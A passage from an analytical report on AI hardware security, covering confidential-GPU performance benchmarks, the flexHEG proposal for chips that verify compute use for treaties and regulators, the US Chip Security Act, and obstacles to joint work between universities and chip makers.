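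Asad and Grunseid don't make clear who wrote each patch. They call the patches NVIDIA's in one place and say in another that they built them themselves. With the patches, they measured losses of about 1% on a single GPU, and 6.5% in the worst case. But they tested the patches on a 72-billion-parameter model and the unmodified software on an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model would probably have lost less even without the patches, because its steps take longer.

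Yin and Wang worked on vLLM, another serving program. Turning off its overlapping scheduler with a single setting raised throughput on a B300 from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without confidential mode. A patch of about 30 lines worked better when the machine was busy, raising throughput from 5,026 to 5,518, compared with a normal 6,020. The patch therefore reached 92% of normal speed and recovered about half of the loss, although Yin and Wang claim that it recovers up to 92% of the loss.

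They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model in confidential mode from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds. They describe the difference as a 34-fold slowdown caused by confidential mode, but both figures come from confidential runs. An inefficient loading program may have caused much of the 287-second load time.

### What the loss means in money

An operator that loses 5% of its throughput needs about 1,053 GPUs (1,000 ÷ 0.95) to do the work of 1,000. At the 17.5% loss Wang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-30B-A3B, it would need about 1,212. At 1.5%, it would need 1,016.

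Choosing the right number of GPUs can save more than tuning confidential mode. MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four B200s at 94% of its speed on eight, so an operator using eight would pay for twice the hardware and gain little speed. Despite NVIDIA's whole-server rule, customers may be able to use part of a server. Yin and Wang ran two separate customers' virtual machines on one B300 server, each with two GPUs. The customers could not verify the host software that controls NVLink traffic between GPUs, so this cheaper arrangement requires more trust in the cloud company.

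Confidential mode can add to electricity costs by using more energy per token. In Asad and Grunseid's unmodified Qwen3-8B test with 64 requests, power fell from 687 to 543 watts while throughput fell by 39%, so each token took about 29% more energy. With well-tuned software, the difference almost disappears. Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential mode doesn't increase energy use, because an idle GPU draws less power, but this is true of energy per second, not energy per token.

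For a small model, a CPU may be cheaper than a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B inside Intel TDX and lost less than 10% of throughput on one processor, broadly in line with the 5% the 2020 report cited for a much smaller network. At Google Cloud's prices for spare capacity, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU when batches were small. The two cost the same at a batch size of 128, and longer inputs also favoured the GPU. Intel supported the research and provided hardware, but the result is plausible because a small model with few users leaves most of an H100 idle.

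### What a fair benchmark should report

A single percentage is of little use without the conditions behind it. A buyer should look for:

- Results from the same machine with confidential mode on and off, and nothing else changed.
- The CPU, the number of GPUs, how the model is divided among them, and the versions of the driver and serving software, including any patches.
- The model, its numerical precision, the lengths of inputs and outputs, and the number of simultaneous requests.
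- Throughput and waiting times, including the slowest requests, with losses calculated from the normal result.
- Repeated runs and their spread. Yin and Wang's B300 results are mostly single runs.
- The security settings. Wang and colleagues had Secure Boot switched off.
- The time to start, attest and load the model, and the price and energy per token.

The machine also needs a restart between runs. Asad and Grunseid first measured a loss of 16% on a workload that actually lost 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state.

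### Training and other gaps

Training has received less attention than running finished models. On eight B200s in one server, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode made each training step 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model. With 8-bit arithmetic, the 41-billion-parameter model took 24% longer, but their summary omits this result and gives a range of 10–13%. Graphcore's ITX slowed training by less than 5%, but on a different kind of chip and with smaller networks.

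Lee, Wang and colleagues from the University of Southern California had earlier estimated a much larger slowdown in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), where training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average. They imitated the encryption with their own software because NVIDIA had not released a suitable driver. The B200 results suggest that this estimate greatly overstates the slowdown on a current server.

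None of these teams measured training across many servers, which the largest models require. Confidential mode should slow this kind of training more, because it stops a network card from reading GPU memory directly, so the data has to pass through the CPU at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s between confidential GPU machines, versus 40 GB/s normally. Sending 60 GB of updates once would take 20 seconds instead of 1.5, and training repeats such exchanges constantly.

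The same obstacle affects companies that use one group of servers to read prompts and another to write answers, and there are no measurements of that arrangement either. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to allow direct transfers once both the GPU and the network card support it, but their system still lacked the necessary hardware and drivers.

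## FlexHEG: a proposal for chips that prove how they are used

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would let whoever runs a machine prove to an outsider, such as a regulator or a rival country that has signed a treaty on AI, what the machine has computed. Confidential computing, by contrast, hides a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. David Dalrymple devised the flexHEG concept, and an August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, gives an early version. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a three-part report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, expands on it. Nobody appears to have built a complete flexHEG device.

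Suppose two countries agree that neither will train a model using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Inspectors could read a developer's records, but the records might be false, and reading them would expose the developer's methods. With flexHEG, the chips would count the operations and sign a statement that the total is within the limit, without revealing the total.

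### How the aim differs from confidential computing

| | Confidential computing | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the assurance | The customer whose data or model is on the machine | A regulator or treaty partner |
| Whom the design distrusts | The machine's operator | The chip's owner and user, possibly including a government |
| What the hardware proves | Which firmware and software the machine loaded | What the chip computed, and with which other chips |
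| Physical attacks | Mostly out of scope | In scope |
| Who sets the rules | The customer, by deciding when to release keys | Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states |

FlexHEG and confidential computing both need a root of trust, attestation, encrypted links between chips and firmware that accepts only signed updates. Petrie and colleagues expect early flexHEG systems to combine existing confidential computing with a modified network card. They propose using flexHEG to ensure, among other things, that a model runs only on approved devices with its safeguards intact. This is similar to the key release that model companies can already set up on confidential GPUs.

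The aims can also conflict. A flexHEG device has to observe what the accelerator is doing, but NVIDIA's confidential mode stops other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory directly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that NVIDIA might have to change this restriction.

### The guarantee processor and the enclosure

The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors the accelerator, checks its work against a rule and signs the result. Because it is much simpler than a GPU, its developers could publish the whole design without giving away a chip maker's secrets. Outsiders could then compare the design with scans of randomly selected chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor about as powerful as one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors on a Blackwell GPU, so it can recompute a sample of the GPU's results and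 catch false ones.

They favour placing it at an "interlock", a point that all data must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. An interlock on the accelerator chip itself would be the hardest to bypass, but only the chip maker could add one. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years for chips with built-in flexHEG to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development. A network card is quicker to replace, and another company can make it, as Amazon does for its NVIDIA NVL72 racks. But the card handles traffic to the wider network, so an interlock there would probably miss data that GPUs exchange directly over NVLink.

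The enclosure surrounds the accelerator and the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows a later inspector whether someone has opened it, is enough to verify how a chip was used in the past. If the chip also has to obey rules in future, the enclosure must respond to tampering immediately, because otherwise the owner could break it open, remove the guarantee processor and keep using the accelerator.

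One way to detect a break-in is to embed a fine conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls and measure its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. The enclosure would then erase the secret keys and, if its designers chose, destroy the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest destroying it with a surge of voltage from capacitors, or with tiny one-time switches built into the chip. A more experimental option is nanothermite, a material that burns intensely when ignited.

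Cooling makes this harder. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through while keeping probes out. Enclosing a whole rack would be easier to engineer, but technicians couldn't replace a failed part without opening it, and an attacker who got in would reach many GPUs at once.

The rules can change after installation. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough authorised parties, for example three of five governments, had signed it. To stop owners from ignoring updates, it could block the accelerator unless they installed one every few months.

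### Counting computation across several accelerators

A developer with its own data centre could claim that 80% of its machines were answering users' questions when all of them were training one model. Adding up the developer's own declarations would not reveal this. Petrie and Aarne's method instead follows the data from chip to chip:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again, which clears its memory.
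2. The interlock gives its accelerator a new identity and sets the count to zero.
3. As the accelerator works, the interlock adds to the count.
4. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its log, which lists every accelerator that contributed and its count.
5. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators missing from its own log. For those already there, it keeps the higher count.

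The table shows two accelerators, A and B, passing a result back and forth. The last column shows what would happen if each kept one running total instead of a log.

| Event | A's log | B's log | Single total for the latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOPs | A: 2,000 | B: 0 | 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 | 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 FLOPs | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 |
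| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 5,000 |

The true figure is 3,000. With a single total, A would add the 3,000 it receives to its own 2,000 and count its own work twice. The log avoids this because it keeps A's contribution separate. For a million accelerators, the log would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

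A developer might try to evade the limit by stopping a training run just below it, saving the half-trained model and loading it into a "new" run as outside data. To prevent this, the interlock records a fingerprint of all data that enters the system. An auditor then has to confirm that the data is what the developer claims, or that it has existed for some minimum time. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOPs and the minimum is three months, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne say 30 months because they count ten restarts.)

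Step 3 is the weakest part. The method assumes that the interlock knows how much work its own accelerator has done, and Petrie and Aarne suggest sources for this such as the GPU's performance counters, the code it runs and its power use. But Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone who controls the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs. Getting a reliable count from one accelerator is therefore harder than combining counts from many.

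### What the four development projects would need

Petrie and Aarne divide the work into four projects, with a total budget of $10 million to $100 million.

| Project | Skills | Person-years | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Hardware engineering and security; running data centres | 2–10 | A design based on existing seals, locks and cameras | Outside experts try to break in; operators check that they can still do maintenance |
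| Guarantee processor | Chip design and analysis | 2–4 to study existing network cards; 10–40 to design a new circuit block | A published design, and manufactured samples | Attacks on the samples; audits for hidden backdoors |
| Accurate record of the computation | Applied mathematics; firmware | About 24 | A language for describing work spread over many accelerators, with ways to check each entry | Typical AI workloads on a programmable network card |
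| Automated checking | Computer science; mathematics | 4 for simple rules; 10 or more for complex ones | Software that decides from the records whether a workload obeyed the rule | Experts try to disguise forbidden work |

Together these come to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts into a working system. No single partner has all the skills. Universities could do much of the mathematics, but the enclosure project requires information from data-centre operators about how often technicians open servers and why.

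The processor project needs the cooperation of network card makers. Petrie and Aarne would start by studying NVIDIA's ConnectX and Amazon's Nitro, then design an open block, perhaps based on OpenTitan. Outsiders can study a card they buy, but they usually cannot install their own firmware on it, because the card accepts only firmware its maker has signed.

Recording the computation is the most ambitious project. A developer cannot always describe a workload in advance, because the path through a mixture-of-experts model is determined only as it runs. The accelerator or its CPU would therefore report each operation as it happened, and the guarantee processor would recompute a random sample. To design these checks, engineers need to know exactly when a GPU changes each part of its memory. The IBM and Ohio State study of the H100 showed how little outsiders can learn about a GPU's internal behaviour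 without the maker's help.

The volume of data could also be much larger than Petrie and Aarne expect. They assume that each accelerator starts ten operations a second and needs 1 kilobyte to describe each one, so 100,000 accelerators would produce 1 gigabyte of records per second. But in Asad and Grunseid's test of a language model on a B200, the GPU received about 185 pieces of work in 4.5 milliseconds, or roughly 40,000 a second. Training runs may use fewer, longer operations, but the records would still need to be far more compact than Petrie and Aarne assume.

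Petrie and Aarne think that an outside team could develop most of the technology and that help from accelerator makers would speed up the work dramatically. Putting it into a major data centre would require "substantial cooperation" from the companies that make or manage the components. If that went smoothly, they expect deployment within two to four years. They aimed to have flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, which is almost certainly no longer possible.

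IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay by Ammann and Dalrymple, proposes a three-year public programme costing about $30 million. One integrated team, or several competing ones, would build a prototype and show it working in realistic conditions, consulting chip designers and cloud companies throughout. Industry would then turn it into a product. Ammann and Dalrymple argue that companies won't start this work themselves because none has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives. They also warn that scattered academic grants would produce slow results with little relevance to the latest hardware.

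A treaty would also require governments that distrust each other to develop hardware jointly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival states could review an existing design together or create a new one, with engineers justifying each choice to the other side. If that failed, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two disagreed. This might double the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip, and both sides would still have to trust the enclosure.

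### What has been built and funded

The closest thing to an early demonstration of flexHEG predates the flexHEG reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a proof of concept that the non-profit built with Mithril Security, a start-up. In their scenario, a company leases its model to a customer who runs it on their own machines. The model ran inside Intel SGX, which hid the weights from the customer. The software also reported the customer's usage and gave the owner an off-switch that the customer couldn't remove.

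The demonstration ran on CPUs, and the two organisations acknowledged that it was not necessarily ready for use because of its speed and its vulnerability to certain hardware attacks. The attacks are the more serious problem, because the customer has the machine and can open it. The code is open source, but no chip maker or university took part.

Mithril and another company, EQTY Lab, have since worked on records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY's approach, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software each loads, and another key signs the code and data used in training. An auditor can then check the developer's logs against the signatures. This works with existing chips, but the developer has to show the auditor the logs.

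The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants from Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson.

| Recipient | Recommended amount |
|---|---|
| Earendil, for two projects on security layers and standards | $1,342,000 |
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
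| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila, a research institute in Quebec | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |

About a quarter of the money was for universities and Mila, and none was for an accelerator maker. The fund's *Application Announcement* had asked for work to speed up prototypes of flexHEG-enabled chips. The results so far appear modest. Petrie and Aarne mention one existing prototype, which measures power use in detail. That could help identify what a chip is doing, but it is far from a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure.

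Monfared and colleagues at Worcester and Amherst took a different approach that needs no trusted hardware. A remote computer sends the GPU a puzzle, such as two random matrices to multiply, and times the answer. If the GPU is secretly busy with something else, the answer should arrive late. Another test times access to data to check whether it is in the GPU's own memory, since fetching it from elsewhere takes longer. The researchers found that these delays reveal patterns of use, but they present the delays as indicators, not proof. The puzzles also consume power and computing time. It is unclear whether the flexHEG grant paid for this work.

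### Could it be secure, and would it be safe?

The largest technical doubt is whether the hardware can resist tampering. Petrie and Aarne count only four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these four, though researchers broke an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a nation state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. None of the four devices protects a chip that runs as hot as a modern accelerator.

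They reply that a cheating government would have to tamper with thousands of chips without anyone noticing, and that seals, cameras, inspections and intelligence agencies could make that very risky. This argument is good for verification, where the aim is to discourage secret cheating, but much weaker when a government seizes a data centre openly. Only a tamper response that works every time would help then, and nobody has shown one on an AI accelerator.

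Current GPU TEEs cannot substitute for FlexHEG. NVIDIA does not claim to protect against sophisticated physical attacks, and TEE.fail later showed that cheap equipment is enough to fake a confidential GPU's attestation. A developer bound by a treaty would own the building and have years to tamper with the machines. Even a perfect TEE proves only what ran inside it, so the developer could do forbidden work with confidential mode switched off. Petrie and Aarne therefore think TEEs may be adequate for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat them would be hard to hide, but only a stopgap for international agreements.

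Because the control can stop a chip, anyone who obtained enough of the signing keys could disable a country's data centres with a single update. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one bloc might use a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips. Requiring several signatures reduces the risk, and the flexHEG design keeps the self-destruct circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The designers could also include a minimum level of service that no update can remove, but if this permanent part had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation.

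Petrie and colleagues also concede that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". They answer that rules could require approval from several major states, and that a system limited to verification would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. The second point is mostly right, though easy, automatic verification could still encourage governments to demand reports they would not have bothered to collect by hand. A verification-only version is also easier to defend because leaving out enforcement removes most of the danger of remote shutdown.

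There are some rules no chip can enforce. For example, when a model searches software for weaknesses, the computation looks the same whether its user plans to repair them or exploit them. FlexHEG also cannot cover accelerators built without it, including all those already in use, unless someone retrofits them.

### Chip makers and the Chip Security Act

In the United States, the debate is about a much simpler guarantee, that an exported chip has not been smuggled to China. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and chip makers have publicly opposed it. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA responded to proposals for tracking hardware by saying "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces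 expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

NVIDIA may have been less doubtful in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, quotes Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, who recalled NVIDIA's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. This account comes from a politician who wants the bill to pass. Foster said NVIDIA put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

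NVIDIA's actions partly support his account. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring GPUs. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that NVIDIA confirmed the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. NVIDIA went further on 30 November 2026. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it will require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool to verify their chips' identity and location for US government audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

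This doesn't contradict NVIDIA's statement about secret devices, because customers know about the tool. But the tool weakens the argument that checking location is infeasible. NVIDIA has not said publicly whether a smuggler could deceive it.

The bill has become fairly flexible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes it as mandating location verification, but ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it does not force companies to add location-tracking technology or a remote off-switch. The bill's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), supports the second account, since it defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce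 Department would have a year after the bill became law to choose what to require.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company could move incriminating items off-site beforehand if it knew when the auditors were coming. The criticism is fair, and surprise inspections would address it.

The bill is now close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker who had to approve the move agreed to include the bill in the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the measures had changed little. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

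How much the law helps flexHEG depends on which method the Commerce Department chooses. Audits and company declarations would need no new hardware. The strictest option is a "ping", in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip has to sign its reply with a key that never leaves it, so that a smuggler can't answer with a different machine. Confidential GPUs already have such a key for attestation, and a guarantee processor would need one too.

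## What the cases share, where they differ and what slows joint work

Seven efforts have put security features into accelerators or into hardware that accelerators could use. They differ most in who started them and whether anyone uses the result.

| Case | Who began it | Who paid | Universities' part | What the partners published | Result and time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential GPUs | Microsoft Research with a researcher in Lisbon; later NVIDIA and Azure | Apparently the companies | One of three authors of the first design | The Graviton paper and overviews of the H100, but not its firmware | On sale; a little over five years from the paper to general release |
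| Graphcore's ITX | Microsoft and Graphcore | Apparently the companies | None | A paper on the design and its performance | Prototype chip in 2020; no known product |
| Google's TPU 8tx | Google, with AMD | Apparently the companies | None known | Announcements, and earlier reviews of AMD's firmware | Announced in November 2026; no release date |
| CHERI | University of Cambridge and SRI International | Public funders, Arm and other companies | Invented it and still lead the research | Specification, software and formal proofs | Arm prototype in 2022, eight years after Arm began work with Cambridge; no product from the British programme by July 2025 |
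| OpenTitan | Google and lowRISC | Partner companies | ETH Zurich is a partner and designed the original processor core | The chip's logic and tests | In laptops after more than seven years |
| Caliptra | AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA | Member companies | No formal role | The logic of the block | First release after about two years; in use at Google Cloud |
| FlexHEG | David Dalrymple | Private donors and ARIA | Some research grants | Design reports | No complete device |

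Confidential GPUs, OpenTitan and Caliptra are in use, and each had a very large buyer of chips among its early partners: Microsoft for the GPUs, Google for OpenTitan, and both for Caliptra. Such a partner seems close to essential, but it does not guarantee that a design will be adopted, since Microsoft also worked on ITX, which has no known customers.

Openness explains much less of the difference in speed. Caliptra's founders published their design and had a first release in two years, partly because they reused components from OpenTitan. OpenTitan's partners also published their logic but took more than seven years. NVIDIA kept its firmware private and had a product in about five years.

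### The stages of joint development

The projects went through much the same stages, though not always in the same order:

1. The partners agree on a threat model. This settles many later costs. Because NVIDIA trusts the memory inside the H100's package, for example, it doesn't have to encrypt it.
2. They design the feature. A design on paper needs no factory, so universities can compete with companies here, and most of the published designs for protecting accelerators are academic.
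3. They build a prototype, usually a cheap one. Microsoft's researchers emulated Graviton on ordinary graphics cards, Cambridge put CHERI on an FPGA, and NVIDIA adapted circuits that the A100 already had.
4. The chip maker's product team decides what goes in before tape-out. NVIDIA's security engineers made their request for the H100 late in its development and still succeeded. No university is known to have taken part in this decision for an accelerator.
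5. Outsiders test the result. Fraunhofer examines OpenTitan designs before and after tape-out, but the researchers who tested the H100 had to wait until they could get a finished one.
6. Companies agree on standards so that their parts work together. This can hold up a feature even after the chip is finished, as with TDISP on Blackwell.
7. Somebody maintains the feature for years by fixing flaws, updating reference values and keeping the software working.

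Universities do well at design, prototyping and testing. They have almost no part in deciding, before tape-out, whether a good idea goes into a product or waits for the next one, and they seldom have the staff for maintenance.

### Obstacles that the cases show

Trade secrets greatly slow outside researchers. The IBM and Ohio State team had to reconstruct how the H100's confidential mode works before testing it, and could not reconstruct all of it. NVIDIA understandably wants to protect its firmware from competitors, but this secrecy also hides it from people who would look for flaws and report them.

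Google and AMD got around this in their joint firmware review, where Google saw AMD's source code and still published a report. A university could work on the same terms if the agreement protected its right to publish. But it would have less bargaining power than Google, which rents out AMD's processors on a large scale. In OpenTitan and Caliptra, the partners instead publish the logic and leave out the parts that belong to a foundry. Competitors are willing to share a root of trust because few customers choose a chip for it. They would probably be much less willing to share the design of a GPU's command processor.

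Universities also struggle to get the newest hardware in a usable form. The ETH Zurich team could not test a B100 in confidential mode because no cloud company offered one. Researchers at the University of Southern California had no suitable driver from NVIDIA, and their estimate of the slowdown in training looks far too high for current servers. Buyers who relied on that estimate could have rejected confidential training needlessly.

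Arm responded by making several hundred Morello boards available. The British government also plans to buy a £750 million supercomputer that combines different kinds of AI chip, according to the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It will run real research workloads, so it should help academics who want to measure speed. Loaned boards suit security researchers better, because their work involves replacing drivers, acting as a hostile host and sometimes attaching probes to the memory. The operator of a shared supercomputer is unlikely to welcome any of this.

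The cost of a test chip is an obstacle mainly for universities. ITX took up less than 1% of Graphcore's chip, so a company that is already making a chip can add security features with little extra silicon. A university that wants to try the same idea in silicon has to pay for a whole chip.

It is hard to establish how much that would cost, because foundries usually quote prices for their latest processes in confidence and the chip makers have not published what their security features cost. For a sense of scale, Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing a guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, not counting manufacture. DSIT reports that Fractile, a British company that develops chips for running AI models, raised £165 million in a single round in May 2026. That is about nine times the budget of the British government's new research programme on hardware security.

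Most teams have avoided making new chips by reusing an existing one, as Google does in the 8tx, or by using simulations and FPGAs, as MGX and GuardNN did. Simulations and FPGAs are good for checking a design's logic and estimating its speed, but they are poor guides to side channels, because an FPGA doesn't reproduce the exact timing and power use of the final chip. For academics who need a fabricated chip, DSIT describes a System-on-Chip Design Accelerator, which gives British researchers a design platform, Arm's designs and a route to tape-out. This could make a small research chip affordable, but it won't produce anything comparable to an H100.

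A related problem is that academic research can take longer than a product generation. A doctorate usually takes three to five years. A student who began studying the H100's confidential mode when NVIDIA opened it to early users in July 2023 may only now be finishing, and NVIDIA has since extended the feature to Blackwell and Rubin. The first detailed outside study of the H100 appeared two years after early access began.

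Academic work lasts longer when it doesn't depend on one product. CHERI's specification has outlived several prototypes, and both OpenTitan and Microsoft have reused ETH Zurich's Ibex core. lowRISC employs permanent engineers for the work that follows a research project. Such engineers are scarce, and DSIT cites an estimate that the British semiconductor industry will be 10,400 workers short by 2030 if it grows by 7% a year, with the worst shortage in chip design. The government is putting £12 million into a new doctoral centre for chip design and £20 million into extra support for 500 doctoral students, but students who start now will not finish until around 2030.

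Of the factors that slow joint work, weak demand has the best evidence. CHERI works, but phone makers have not asked for it and no large customer has publicly requested it in a GPU. Microsoft's confidential speech-recognition service was still a preview two years after OpenAI tested it. Google, by contrast, built the 8tx after outside customers began asking for specialised encryption. Cammarota and colleagues warned in 2020 that wider use of cryptographic privacy tools would require customers and institutions to understand the tools and agree on standards for using them, as well as better technology. The same seems to be true of secure hardware.

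This problem is harder for FlexHEG because the chip would restrain the company that buys it. Chip makers have already objected to location tracking, so they are unlikely to add a guarantee processor unless a law requires it or a very large customer demands it.

Governments can create demand by buying. DSIT sets aside £400 million of the supercomputer's budget for specialised chips, including £150 million promised in advance for new chips that run trained models. It also says government can set expectations for security in the systems it buys. A contract that required attestation or memory safety would give a small chip maker a reason to add those features, and would help CHERI more than another research grant would.

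The last obstacle in this group is disagreement over which attacks the hardware should resist. Intel and AMD exclude the physical attacks that TEE.fail demonstrated, while FlexHEG's designers treat them as central. The researchers who found the weakness therefore have no joint repair to work on, and the location checks that operators have added do not change the hardware. If partners agreed on a threat model at the start, a university would at least know whether a chip maker intends to act on its results, although physical attacks would be no easier to stop.

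### Obstacles with weaker evidence

Restrictions on publishing have delayed results in these cases, but there is no record that they suppressed any. The TEE.fail team and Gu and colleagues told the chip makers before publishing. But this evidence is biased, because a researcher who signed a restrictive agreement and then could not publish would leave little trace.

One remedy is for the funder to require openness. Under ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), teams must release all the software they produce under two permissive open-source licences, MIT and Apache 2.0. They keep ownership of anything they bring to the project. In exceptional circumstances they can ask not to publish a result, and ARIA decides case by case. These terms benefit the public, but they could be awkward for a team that needs a chip maker's confidential documents, which would have to satisfy both the funder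 and the chip maker.

Export controls could cause a similar conflict. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States, and may need a licence. Research that a university intends to publish is largely exempt, but it can lose the exemption if the researchers accept limits on publication. A non-disclosure agreement with a chip maker could therefore also restrict which students can join the project.

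None of the seven cases has a documented delay caused by export controls, and some of the work crossed borders easily. For instance, British missions took Morello boards to the United States and Australia. DSIT offers chip companies help with export licences, which suggests that the companies find the process burdensome. But this help is for companies that want to sell abroad, so it is only indirect evidence of a problem for university researchers.

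### Does competition law stand in the way?

An appendix to the 2020 report explains why competing companies might hesitate to work together. American courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those that fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Safety is a poor defence, and the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that competing on price would lead to unsafe work, calling it an attack on the purpose of the law. The appendix also argues that cooperation can produce new products, spread know-how and save money through scale.

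The official guidance has since become less clear. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice withdrew their joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The agencies later opened an inquiry into replacing them, with comments due by 24 April 2026.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of legal action can discourage companies from collaborating, even if they would probably win. He adds that private businesses and individuals bring most American antitrust cases. A government official's assurance would therefore not remove all the risk. EU regulators sound more encouraging. A 2023 regulation that Felstead quotes states that joint research is most likely to promote progress when the partners contribute complementary skills. A university and a chip maker fit that description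 well.

Felstead writes about companies that develop AI models, as did most people who discussed AI and antitrust in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a narrow antitrust exemption to let competitors coordinate a slower pace of development. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

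Agreeing to slow down is legally much riskier than agreeing on a security feature. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat an agreement to slow down as a limit on output or innovation, and that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act would protect it only partially. Chip makers who share a root of trust don't agree to make fewer chips or charge more for them. Felstead notes that under the same act, courts apply the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards.

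Sharing news of a flaw should carry even less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by the two agencies that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise concerns. The statement covers exchanges about threats and defences that leave out prices, output and customers. Reports of a hardware flaw that affects several makers would fit. Companies that want more certainty can ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan.

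The hardware cases support this more relaxed view. AMD and NVIDIA compete in GPUs, yet both helped found Caliptra, and several competing chip and storage companies work on OpenTitan. No public account of either project mentions a delay because of competition law. It probably helps that both projects publish their designs and accept outside contributions, and that each company sells its own products.

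The competition-law risk would rise if the members used a shared design to keep others out. SemiAnalysis predicted that Microsoft and Google would each require Caliptra in the chips they buy. Each can set its own conditions as a customer, but if they agreed to refuse other designs, a chip maker that lost business would have a much stronger complaint. For now, people say competition law is an obstacle, but the hardware projects provide little evidence of it.

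### Who writes the protocols

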